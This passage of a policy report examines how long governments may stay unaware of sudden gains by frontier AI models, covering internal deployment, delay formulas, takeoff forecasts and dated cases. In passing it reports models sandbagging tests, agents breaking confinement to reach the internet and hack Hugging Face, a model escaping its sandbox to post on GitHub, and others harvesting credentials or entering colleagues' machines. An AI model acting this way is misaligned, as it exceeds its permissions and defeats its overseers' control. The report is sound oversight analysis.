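# Information asymmetry between frontier AI developers and governments about sudden capability gains

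## What developers know about their models that governments do not

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. It can write software, answer chemistry questions and hold a conversation. The companies that train such models are called frontier developers, though each law that regulates them sets its own threshold for the label. They learn what a new model can do before anyone else does, and governments get most of their information about it from these companies. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows something the other needs and cannot easily find out, as the seller of a used car knows the condition of its gearbox.

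AI models occasionally show a capability gain, a sharp rise in an ability that a government would want to know about, such as breaking into computer networks. A gain can come from training, or from running an existing model with more computing power or better tools. How long a large gain could stay unknown to governments depends on who learns what at each stage of a model's development and use.

### From training data to release

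The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers collect and clean data, pre-train a base model on it, refine the model in post-training, build it into a usable system, deploy the system, and then monitor and update it. In practice, the stages overlap and developers go back and forth between them.

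Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Throughout, staff can track the model's error in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). OpenAI measures this error as log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each correct token in a text kept out of training. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these models typically gave the correct token a probability of roughly 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively.

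Outsiders could not see this curve until OpenAI's chief scientist published it on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the decision to publish took some thought, because the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Developers usually keep such measurements as trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and no comparable figures from other companies are available.

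In post-training, developers refine the base model with examples and rewards, alternating training with tests until the results meet their specifications. Many of a company's test scores come from this stage, and outsiders see only those the company chooses to publish. Engineers then build the model into a system. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. Engineers can make a system more capable without changing the model inside it, by letting it compute for longer or by giving it better software for planning and using tools. A government with complete information about the model could still miss such a gain.

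A company can put an AI system to work for its own staff before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it similarly. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that do a company's most sensitive work while customers also have access to them. Their objection seems right, so internal deployment here means the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it. A regulator who has tried the public version of a model has learned little about what it does with write access to the company's own code.

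The internal version may differ from the public one in other ways. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can launch training runs, and "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which researchers use inside the companies. They also point out that internal deployment may have no starting date, because staff can try a model, come to rely on it and connect it to more of their tools without anyone making a decision that an outsider would recognise as deployment.

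Once a product is on sale, outsiders can learn about it without the company's help. Kwon and Casper list five ways this happens, which are the product's arrival on the market, user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal use provides none of these. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people in and around the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did so, those models would never reach public release, the stage at which outsiders now learn the most.

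Governments do see some things before release. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have given non-public versions of their safety classifiers to the two main government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose testers found ways around them. The Trump administration has a framework for frontier models but had not published it by mid-October 2026, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

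### What the developer holds

Bengio and colleagues treat information asymmetries as a problem separate from the gaps in the science. Even if researchers understood AI models perfectly, policymakers would still lack facts that sit inside the companies: what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, how the model did on internal tests. Companies have respectable reasons for keeping such things back, intellectual property and security among them. Silence can also cover bad practice, and Bengio and colleagues mention the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. In more detail, a developer holds:

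- The weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model itself. Whoever has them can run any test at any time. An outsider cannot simply build a copy to examine, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year. A rich government could find the money, but it would still lack the data and the recipe.
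- Evaluation results, including those for models and versions that the company never announces.
- Logs of what the model did, for whom, and under how much supervision. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether internal models run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Outsiders have no way to work out either answer for themselves.
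- Compute records, which show how much computing power goes to customers and how much to the company's own use. A shift towards internal use can be an early sign of AI R&D automation, meaning AI systems that do the research and engineering behind the next AI systems. Companies worry that such figures would tip off rivals about a new training run well before release. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on a framework from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give Washington a closer look at this kind of work.
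- Incident history. Mills's sources spoke of models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests.

Giving governments a developer's files would not close the gap by itself. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied lawsuits over AI and older automated systems and found seven things that one side tends to have and the other to lack. Four are models, data, documentation and logs, which are hard to use without the other three: expertise, compute and infrastructure. In one case, defence experts who audited the source code of a DNA-matching program called FST found a design choice that was not apparent from its documentation, and later work showed that this choice overstated the likelihood of guilt. Judges declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings over the source code of a similar program,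 TrueAllele. Regulators have powers that private litigants lack, so those figures do not carry over, but regulators could also miss important design choices if they relied on documentation.

Developers' own knowledge is also incomplete. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) often fail to measure the ability they are supposed to measure, and in experiments some models have done worse on tests than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. Pachocki conceded that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more new abilities soon, does not know what they will be, and allows that OpenAI may not be testing for them. By his account in the same article, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year when, after an upgrade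 to one model, answers to long-standing questions began to appear one after another in a single thread on Slack, the office chat service. Presumably, only the people reading that thread knew about the gain at first.

### The delay, step by step

The time that a government spends in the dark has several parts, and different remedies shorten different parts.

Recognition delay, r, runs from the gain, or from an incident that reveals one, to the developer's own awareness of it. Disclosure delay, d, runs from that awareness to the moment when the government hears of it from the developer. Assessment delay, a, runs from the government's first information to an understanding that it can act on. News can also take a route around the company. An outside indicator is a sign of hidden progress that people can see without the developer's cooperation, such as a data centre's power use or a team of researchers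 who stop publishing; o is the time from the gain until such indicators reveal it. Total delay is the time from the gain to a government that understands it, by whichever route the information arrives first:

total delay = min(r + d, o) + a

Suppose a model becomes able to break into well-defended networks on day 0. The company's staff notice on day 20 and spend 45 days confirming the result and deciding whom to tell. They inform the government on day 65, and its experts need 30 days to make sense of the news, so the government understands it on day 95. The government hears sooner from the company than it would from outside analysts, who would have worked it out from power use and hiring by day 120. These numbers are invented, and the table changes them one or two at a time.

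| Case | r | d | o | a | Total delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 45 | 120 | 30 | 95 |
| Developer reports at once | 20 | 0 | 120 | 30 | 50 |
| Outside signs by day 40 | 20 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Outside signs by day 40, somewhat faster report | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Slow recognition, developer reports at once | 90 | 0 | 120 | 30 | 120 |

A reporting rule, such as the deadlines for certain incidents in California's and New York's frontier AI laws, can remove only d. Even with instant reporting, r + a remains, which is 50 days in this example. In a fast takeoff, where AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it within days to a few months, 50 days could be most of the time available. The faster report in the fourth row makes no difference, because the outside signs arrive on day 40 and the company would have to report within 20 days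 of noticing for its report to come first. In the last row, the government understands later than in the first even though the developer behaves impeccably, because the company took three months to notice.

The formula simplifies by using one value of a for both routes, although a report with test results should be far quicker to assess than a rise in an electricity bill. Writing min(r + d + a₁, o + a₂) instead would add another unknown. The formula also assumes that each step ends before the next begins, but an embedded evaluator, an outside tester with standing access inside the company, might begin assessing a model before its developer has finished recognising what it can do. Day 0 is a convention, because a gain may build up over weeks of small changes. And o can be smaller than r, because the victim of an attack by a model may notice it before the model's developer does. According to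 Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Three kinds of ignorance

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed. Legal powers to demand information are of limited help. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator must know which company to ask, and what to ask for, before it can use its powers, but a model used only inside a company gives it no reason to start asking. Cen and colleagues found the same problem in the courts, where claimants need evidence to justify a request for evidence.

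A government can also have the facts and fail to understand them, which is the *a* in the formula. For example, OpenAI's published curve is accurate but hard to use. An official who reads that a model has reached 0.76 has very little idea what that implies. Pachocki listed the difficulties himself, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*: companies measure on different data, so their figures can't be compared; the number doesn't correspond to any task people care about; and it misses the drastic gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Ordinary benchmarks are easier to read, but according to *The Closing Window*, their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. Bengio and colleagues add that some public institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research at all.

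A government may also understand the gain perfectly well but have no power to act on it, which from outside looks much like ignorance. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but its prohibition applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. As Kwon and Casper read the bill, officials could know everything about a model used only inside the company and have no means of enforcement against it. Passing a better law would also take time, since major legislation usually takes years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. The formula omits these problems because it measures only the time until the government understands the gain.

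## How fast AI capability could rise while a government is unaware

How much a government misses during a delay depends on how fast capability grows. If AI improved as slowly as car engines do, officials would miss almost nothing during the 95-day delay in the earlier example. Forecasts of how fast AI could improve differ enormously, and most of the disagreement is about what happens once AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

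### Arguments for a fast takeoff

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how long AI might take to go from human level to far beyond it, a transition he called takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives governments time to train experts, argue and legislate. A moderate one lasts months or years and leaves room for improvised responses. A fast one is over in minutes, hours or days, so people can use only what they prepared in advance. Here, "fast" means days to a few months, which overlaps with the end of Bostrom's fast case and the beginning of his moderate one.

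Bostrom modelled the growth rate of an AI's intelligence as the effort put into improving it (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it further (recalcitrance). The effort grows slowly while humans do the work, but once the AI does most of it, each improvement adds to the effort, and takeoff is fast unless the difficulty grows at least as quickly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expected a faster rise in capability than most. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he predicted a rise over weeks or hours. He argued that humans have accumulated knowledge for thousands of years with roughly the same brains, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code also gets better at improving itself. He thought this process should either die out or accelerate rapidly, because steady growth would require the returns to be balanced exactly. He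 compared it to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, in which each fission had to cause, on average, slightly more than one further fission for the reaction to keep growing. Hanson replied that most useful innovations are small and come from many different places, so a single project is unlikely to get far ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky's argument is much more convincing about the shape of the curve than about its timescale. A runaway process can take a weekend or a decade, depending on how long each cycle of improvement lasts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the reactor comparison into equations, using a "recursive reproduction number" to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. In this model, AI can start to amplify its own progress before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid without any self-amplification.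 An official who waited for a bend in the capability curve could therefore react late, or react to a bend that self-amplification didn't cause.

### Estimates from the returns to research

More recent work tries to estimate the feedback from data. The central quantity is the return to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers, who work on the next doubling. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it:

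- At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 19 per cent longer than the last, and progress fades.
- At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time.
- At r = 1.9, each doubling takes about 28 per cent less time.

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink and add up to a finite total, about 9 times the length of the first doubling at r = 1.2 and under 4 times at r = 1.9. Taken literally, the model implies infinite capability on a particular date. Something must stop this growth before then, so how far software can improve matters as much as r.

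*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on r and cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Its 22 authors include Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. If r stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The estimates come from a period in which humans did the research, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited and the models simplified.

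In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, modelled how fast AI would progress if it could do all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed. They ran the model many times, drawing uncertain quantities at random from ranges: 2-fold to 32-fold for the initial speed-up from automation, 0.4 to 3.6 for r, and 6 to 16 factors of ten for the remaining room for software improvement. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

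Those probabilities depend heavily on the assumed ranges. Davidson and Houlden hold the number of chips fixed, so a shortage of computing power for experiments affects the results only through the speed-up and returns they assume. The room for improvement is even less certain. Replying to a reader, one of them said they had interviewed people about how far software could exceed the brain's efficiency, called the resulting estimates especially speculative, and agreed that a much wider range, with more weight on very dramatic explosions, would be fair. The probabilities also apply only after AI has completely automated AI research, so they are not the overall chance of such rapid progress.

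The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes dates for automation. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in 2025, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of its co-authors, described it as roughly what an 80th-percentile fast outcome would look like. The dates have since moved in both directions:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less speed-up before full automation.
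- In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers.
- In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly.
- In November, the group published an update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references.

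Forecasts that change this much within a year are a weak basis for planning. They also cover only when the automated coder will arrive, which suggests how long a government has to set up its reporting rules. Davidson and Houlden's question is how fast progress would be afterwards, which determines how much AI capability could rise without being reported under those rules.

### The case for slower progress

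Full automation might not cause an explosion at all. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power, and tested the condition on recent data. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in AI capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

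The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first, the return to research, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The second is how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, raises the productivity of AI research. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the same index. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if one extra point makes AI research more than about 15 per cent more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

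Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close companies are to the threshold using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which gives ln(4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In September 2026 they concluded that the feedback loops could not yet sustain an acceleration, though the loops seemed to be getting stronger.

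The finding is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 2024 estimate for pre-training alone. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process, and according to *The Closing Window*, published estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the return to research is ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure. But research inputs have probably sped up too, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies has the spending figures that would settle this.

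Several bottlenecks could slow progress even if the condition held for a while. Researchers need chips to run experiments on new ideas. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if larger models need proportionally larger experiments, but Chan and colleagues find no clear evidence on whether larger models need this. Training runs can take three months or more, so a company cannot simply replace its best model every few days, although it can keep improving the same model after training. Some algorithms may also help only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once algorithmic efficiency exceeds training compute in that case, further algorithmic research does not raise capability until more chips are available.

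If AI can improve only part of the training process, capability could spurt and then stall. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no compute at all, total compute would only halve, so overall efficiency would only double. A government might mistake the spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion, or relax too soon during the stall, since AI could later learn to improve the other stage.

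Progress may also speed up in some fields well before others. Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to favour tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, while messier work lags behind. Hacking is probably easy to check too, because an intruder quickly learns whether an attack worked. If so, economic statistics could look ordinary while AI's hacking ability, which is of great interest to governments, was growing very fast.

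Political resistance could slow capability gains further. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would do more to slow the growth of computing power than to stop a company from using the chips it already has.

On balance, current evidence fits fast but fairly steady growth, with a serious possibility of acceleration within a few years. Chan and colleagues take an explosion more seriously than many economists do. They agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

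### What the measured trend shows

METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, publishes the most widely used measure of the current pace of AI progress. Its researchers collect software and research tasks, measure or estimate how long each would take a skilled person, and run AI models on them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

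The estimated speed of the trend depends on the starting year. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024.

Most later estimates of the doubling time have been longer than 89 days. By 20 February 2026, after new models had come out, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 had fallen to 122.6 days, according to akimakimov in the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*. The newsletter's own estimate, which uses only the record-setting models since 2024, was 100 days. It also estimated a doubling time of 45.5 days over the previous six months, but very few models came out in that period.

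Forecasters have disagreed about where the trend goes next. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, argued that the faster pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizeable share of computing power and companies could no longer expand it so cheaply. The old trend had implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher expected faster progress, having found their own software engineering forecasts much too conservative only a month after making them.

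All of these figures use model release dates, so the public trend can describe the pace of progress well while lagging behind the best unreleased models.

### How much capability grows during a silence

If the time horizon doubles every T days, a silence of t days multiplies it by

2^(t / T)

The table uses reporting gaps of 3, 15 and 90 days. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 3 days under New York's law and within 15 days under California's, and 90 days is about the interval between quarterly reports.

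| Doubling time | 3 days | 15 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 days (the four-month reading) | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.7 |
| 89 days (METR, January 2026, data since 2024) | 1.02 | 1.12 | 2.0 |
| 30 days (about three times faster) | 1.07 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 9 days (about ten times faster) | 1.26 | 3.2 | about 1,000 |
| 3 days (about thirty times faster) | 2 | 32 | about 1 billion |

At today's pace, a government left unaware for 3 or 15 days would miss very little growth in AI capability. METR could not detect the 12 per cent growth expected over 15 days, since its confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Over 90 days, the length of tasks that the latest model can handle would double, for example from five hours to ten. In the earlier hypothetical example, capability would grow to about 2.1 times its starting level during the 95-day delay. Instant reporting would cut the delay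 to 50 days and the growth to about 1.5 times.

The rows for 30 and 9 days show what happens if the horizon's growth speeds up along with AI progress in general, by factors that Davidson and Houlden give about 60 and 20 per cent chances respectively once AI research is fully automated. At the 9-day rate, the horizon would grow about 47-fold in the 50 days that would remain even with instant reporting, compared with 1,500-fold over the full 95 days. Faster disclosure would therefore help a great deal, but officials would still be reading about a system far less capable than its successors.

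The billion in the last row is a sign that the formula has broken down, not a realistic forecast. Ninety days contain thirty 3-day doublings, and 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, that would give a time horizon of nearly 3 million working years. No one could write a task that long or time a person doing it, and METR already has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. A company would also have to keep doubling the horizon every three days for three months without running short of chips, waiting for experiments or reaching the limits of better software. Real growth would level off at some point, but nobody knows how high it would get first.

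The formula can also underestimate how much progress officials missed. It assumes a constant doubling time, but in an explosion each doubling takes less time than the last, so a calculation based on the pace at the start of the silence would be too low.

Even a perfect calculation would cover only software and research tasks, which the time horizon measures, and other abilities can move differently. The *AGI Progress Journal* describes a newer model that did far better on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, but had a slightly shorter time horizon than GPT-5.2, 390 minutes against 394. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't necessarily double the danger. A model that narrowly fails to break into a bank's network could succeed after a 2 per cent improvement.

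A model can also do harm while a government is uninformed, even if its capabilities don't improve in that time. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation coordinated with each other, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face. They did this with abilities they already had, so capability doubling times don't measure the harm of learning about the incident late.

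## Models used inside companies before the public hears of them

METR dates each model by its release, but by then the developer's staff have usually been using it for weeks or months. According to the AI Frontiers commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), every model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spends months inside its company while staff test and refine it.

By release day, the next model is often already in training or in use, so a company's most capable model is usually one that outsiders cannot try. Suppose a company releases each model six weeks after its staff start using it, and time horizons double every 89 days. On release day, its best internal model would have a time horizon about 1.4 times as long as that of the model it had just released (2^(42/89)). If the company waited six months, it would be about 4 times as long. Progress comes in jumps, so the actual lead could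 be much larger or smaller at any given moment.

### How a model goes to work inside a company

Developers save versions of a model, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic used to let staff work with a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested that it was capable and safe enough. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company added a step for this model. For 24 hours, only a small group could use it, and it had no access to the tools that let a model edit and run software by itself. Meanwhile, a team ran about a dozen sets of tests. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's own coding agents, looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the findings, and staff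 gained access on 24 February 2026. The whole process took place inside the company. Staff then used the model widely, often giving it more access and less human supervision than earlier models.

Internal users may also face fewer restrictions than customers. Stix and colleagues note that companies may, for example, limit code execution, internet access and memory in a public version. They give two reasons to expect weaker safeguards inside companies: safeguards often make a model less capable, and a company has less commercial reason to make a tool safe for its own staff than for customers, who can switch to a competitor. They called this speculative in 2025 because outsiders had so little evidence.

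Access to the company's own systems, which models used by customers don't have, probably matters more. A model that reviews code can read unpublished training methods. With write permission, it can also change the code or data that will shape the next model, and if it can execute commands, it can start jobs on the company's computing clusters without waiting for a person.

Accidents at two companies have given outsiders some idea of how much access models have inside companies before release. A researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job, and it ended all similar jobs, including other users'. Early versions also obtained credentials for messaging services and source code by inspecting the memory of running programs. At OpenAI, a model built to work for very long periods logged in to other machines in its user's part of a cluster and tried but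 failed to log in to other employees' machines. OpenAI described the episode in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and classed it as minor.

Much of these models' work is building more models. Charnock and colleagues list uses in AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used the company's coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for a new version of Codex. Some internal tools never become products. Google trained a coding assistant called Gemini for Google on its own proprietary data and kept it for its staff.

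### Why internal use is so quiet

Internal use produces none of the signals that Kwon and Casper listed, such as user reports and scrutiny by competitors, because the model's users all work for the developer and can complain to a colleague.

A developer's silence about a model can lead a government to overestimate the model as well as to overlook it, because outside experts cannot check the developer's claims. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published examples of old flaws that the model had found in widely used software. By 10 April, the security firm AISLE had reported that freely available models could detect several of the same flaws (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). AISLE's test was easier, because its researchers already knew which pieces of code contained the flaws and gave the models only those pieces. An expert at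 another security firm, Gray Swan, replied that searching millions of lines of code was the hard part. Officials who had heard only from Anthropic would not have known about AISLE's result or the objection to it.

Rules that apply only at release leave governments uninformed about models used inside companies. Testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and children's toys, according to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A powerful model can also endanger other people, and it can do so before release if a thief copies its weights, an employee misuses it, or it pursues a goal that nobody gave it. METR concedes that secrecy offers some protection, since thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of.

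The public occasionally learns of an internal model by accident. OpenAI's long-running model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only on Slack, but the contest rules called for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to confine it, then posted its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries cited it. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a rival company, also used the method in an entry. Outsiders therefore benefited from the work of a model they knew very little about.

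### Five cases with dates

The table gives the earliest dates that companies or journalists have made public for five models. "By" means on or before that date. "Release" means general release, not access for selected partners.

| Model | First known internal use | First known government knowledge | Public announcement | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | Unknown | March 2023 | March 2023 |
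| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | By 29 March 2026, perhaps by about 10 March | 7 April 2026, after a leak on 26 March | None; partners only |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | By 20 May 2026 | Unknown | 20 May 2026 (a result in mathematics); 20 July (the pause) | None known |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | By September 2026 | Unknown | September 2026 (the claim); 6 October (722 manuscripts) | None by 6 October 2026 |
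| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 (tests) | Unknown | By 28 September 2026, through the press | Planned for October 2026, then shelved |

Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. They found other long gaps too. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a model that generates speech, in late 2022 and kept it internal for more than a year. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out.

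Mythos Preview is the only model in the table with a date for government knowledge. Counting from 24 February, when staff gained access:

- 14 days to about 10 March, by which time, on one account, Anthropic had warned US officials.
- 30 days to the leak, when Fortune (2026) reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store.
- 33 days to 29 March, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials.
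- 42 days to the announcement and the limited release.

The first of these dates is poorly supported. Nolan wrote on 10 April that Anthropic had warned officials at least a month earlier, and credited Axios. But the Axios report was published on 29 March, only 12 days before Nolan's, and gave no date for the first warning. The Miami Herald adds only that Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model's full capabilities before the limited release. The safer conclusion is that some part of the US government knew within 33 days of the start of wide internal use on 24 February, about half the 65 days in the earlier invented example. But 24 February is a late starting point, because Anthropic had seen early signs of the model's strength during training.

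A single date for "the government" also hides large differences between agencies. Anthropic said it had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services from hackers. On 21 April, 56 days after Anthropic's staff gained access, CISA still could not use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By then, CAISI was reportedly testing it and the National Security Agency was using it. CISA could not check Anthropic's account of what the model could do, although its job was to help companies defend themselves against such models.

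The time a model spends inside a company can be useful if the government knows about it. AI Frontiers calls this period an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders could use the new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get something similar. Officials had nine days before the announcement of Mythos Preview if they first heard about it on 29 March, or 28 days if they heard on 10 March. They would have had the whole 42 days if Anthropic had told them when staff gained access.

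In May, OpenAI announced that its internal long-horizon model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* dates the announcement to 20 May. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that the model had got around restrictions during internal use, including in the GitHub episode, and that the company had paused access. OpenAI had built new safeguards and restored limited access several weeks before this disclosure. Nobody outside the company could have objected before the restart unless OpenAI had told them privately, and its account of the episode doesn't mention any government. The account also gives no dates for the model's first use or the pause, so it is unknown how long before the disclosure they happened.

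The last two models in the table have no known start date. This report names OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model after the company's September claim about the equations that describe how fluids move. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) covered the manuscripts that followed on 6 October. News of GPT-6.1 Astra came through Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In those tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set. Testing isn't the same as internal deployment, and staff may never have used the model for real work.

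This is a small and unrepresentative sample. All five models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a model that a company has never disclosed cannot appear in the table, however long it has been in use. Leaving out undisclosed models makes the gaps look shorter than they are. If a company started using ten models on the same day and disclosed five after six weeks and the other five after two years, an observer one year in could date only the first five and would calculate an average gap of six weeks, although the true average would be 55 weeks.

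The "unknown" entries in the government column also need careful reading, because officials may have received confidential briefings that nobody has reported. The table does show that long gaps happen. A frontier model can be in use for six months before its release, and a company can find a serious safety problem, stop using a model and start again before the public hears of any of it. The data are not enough to reliably estimate how common such gaps are or how long the longest has been.

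### The pressure to release

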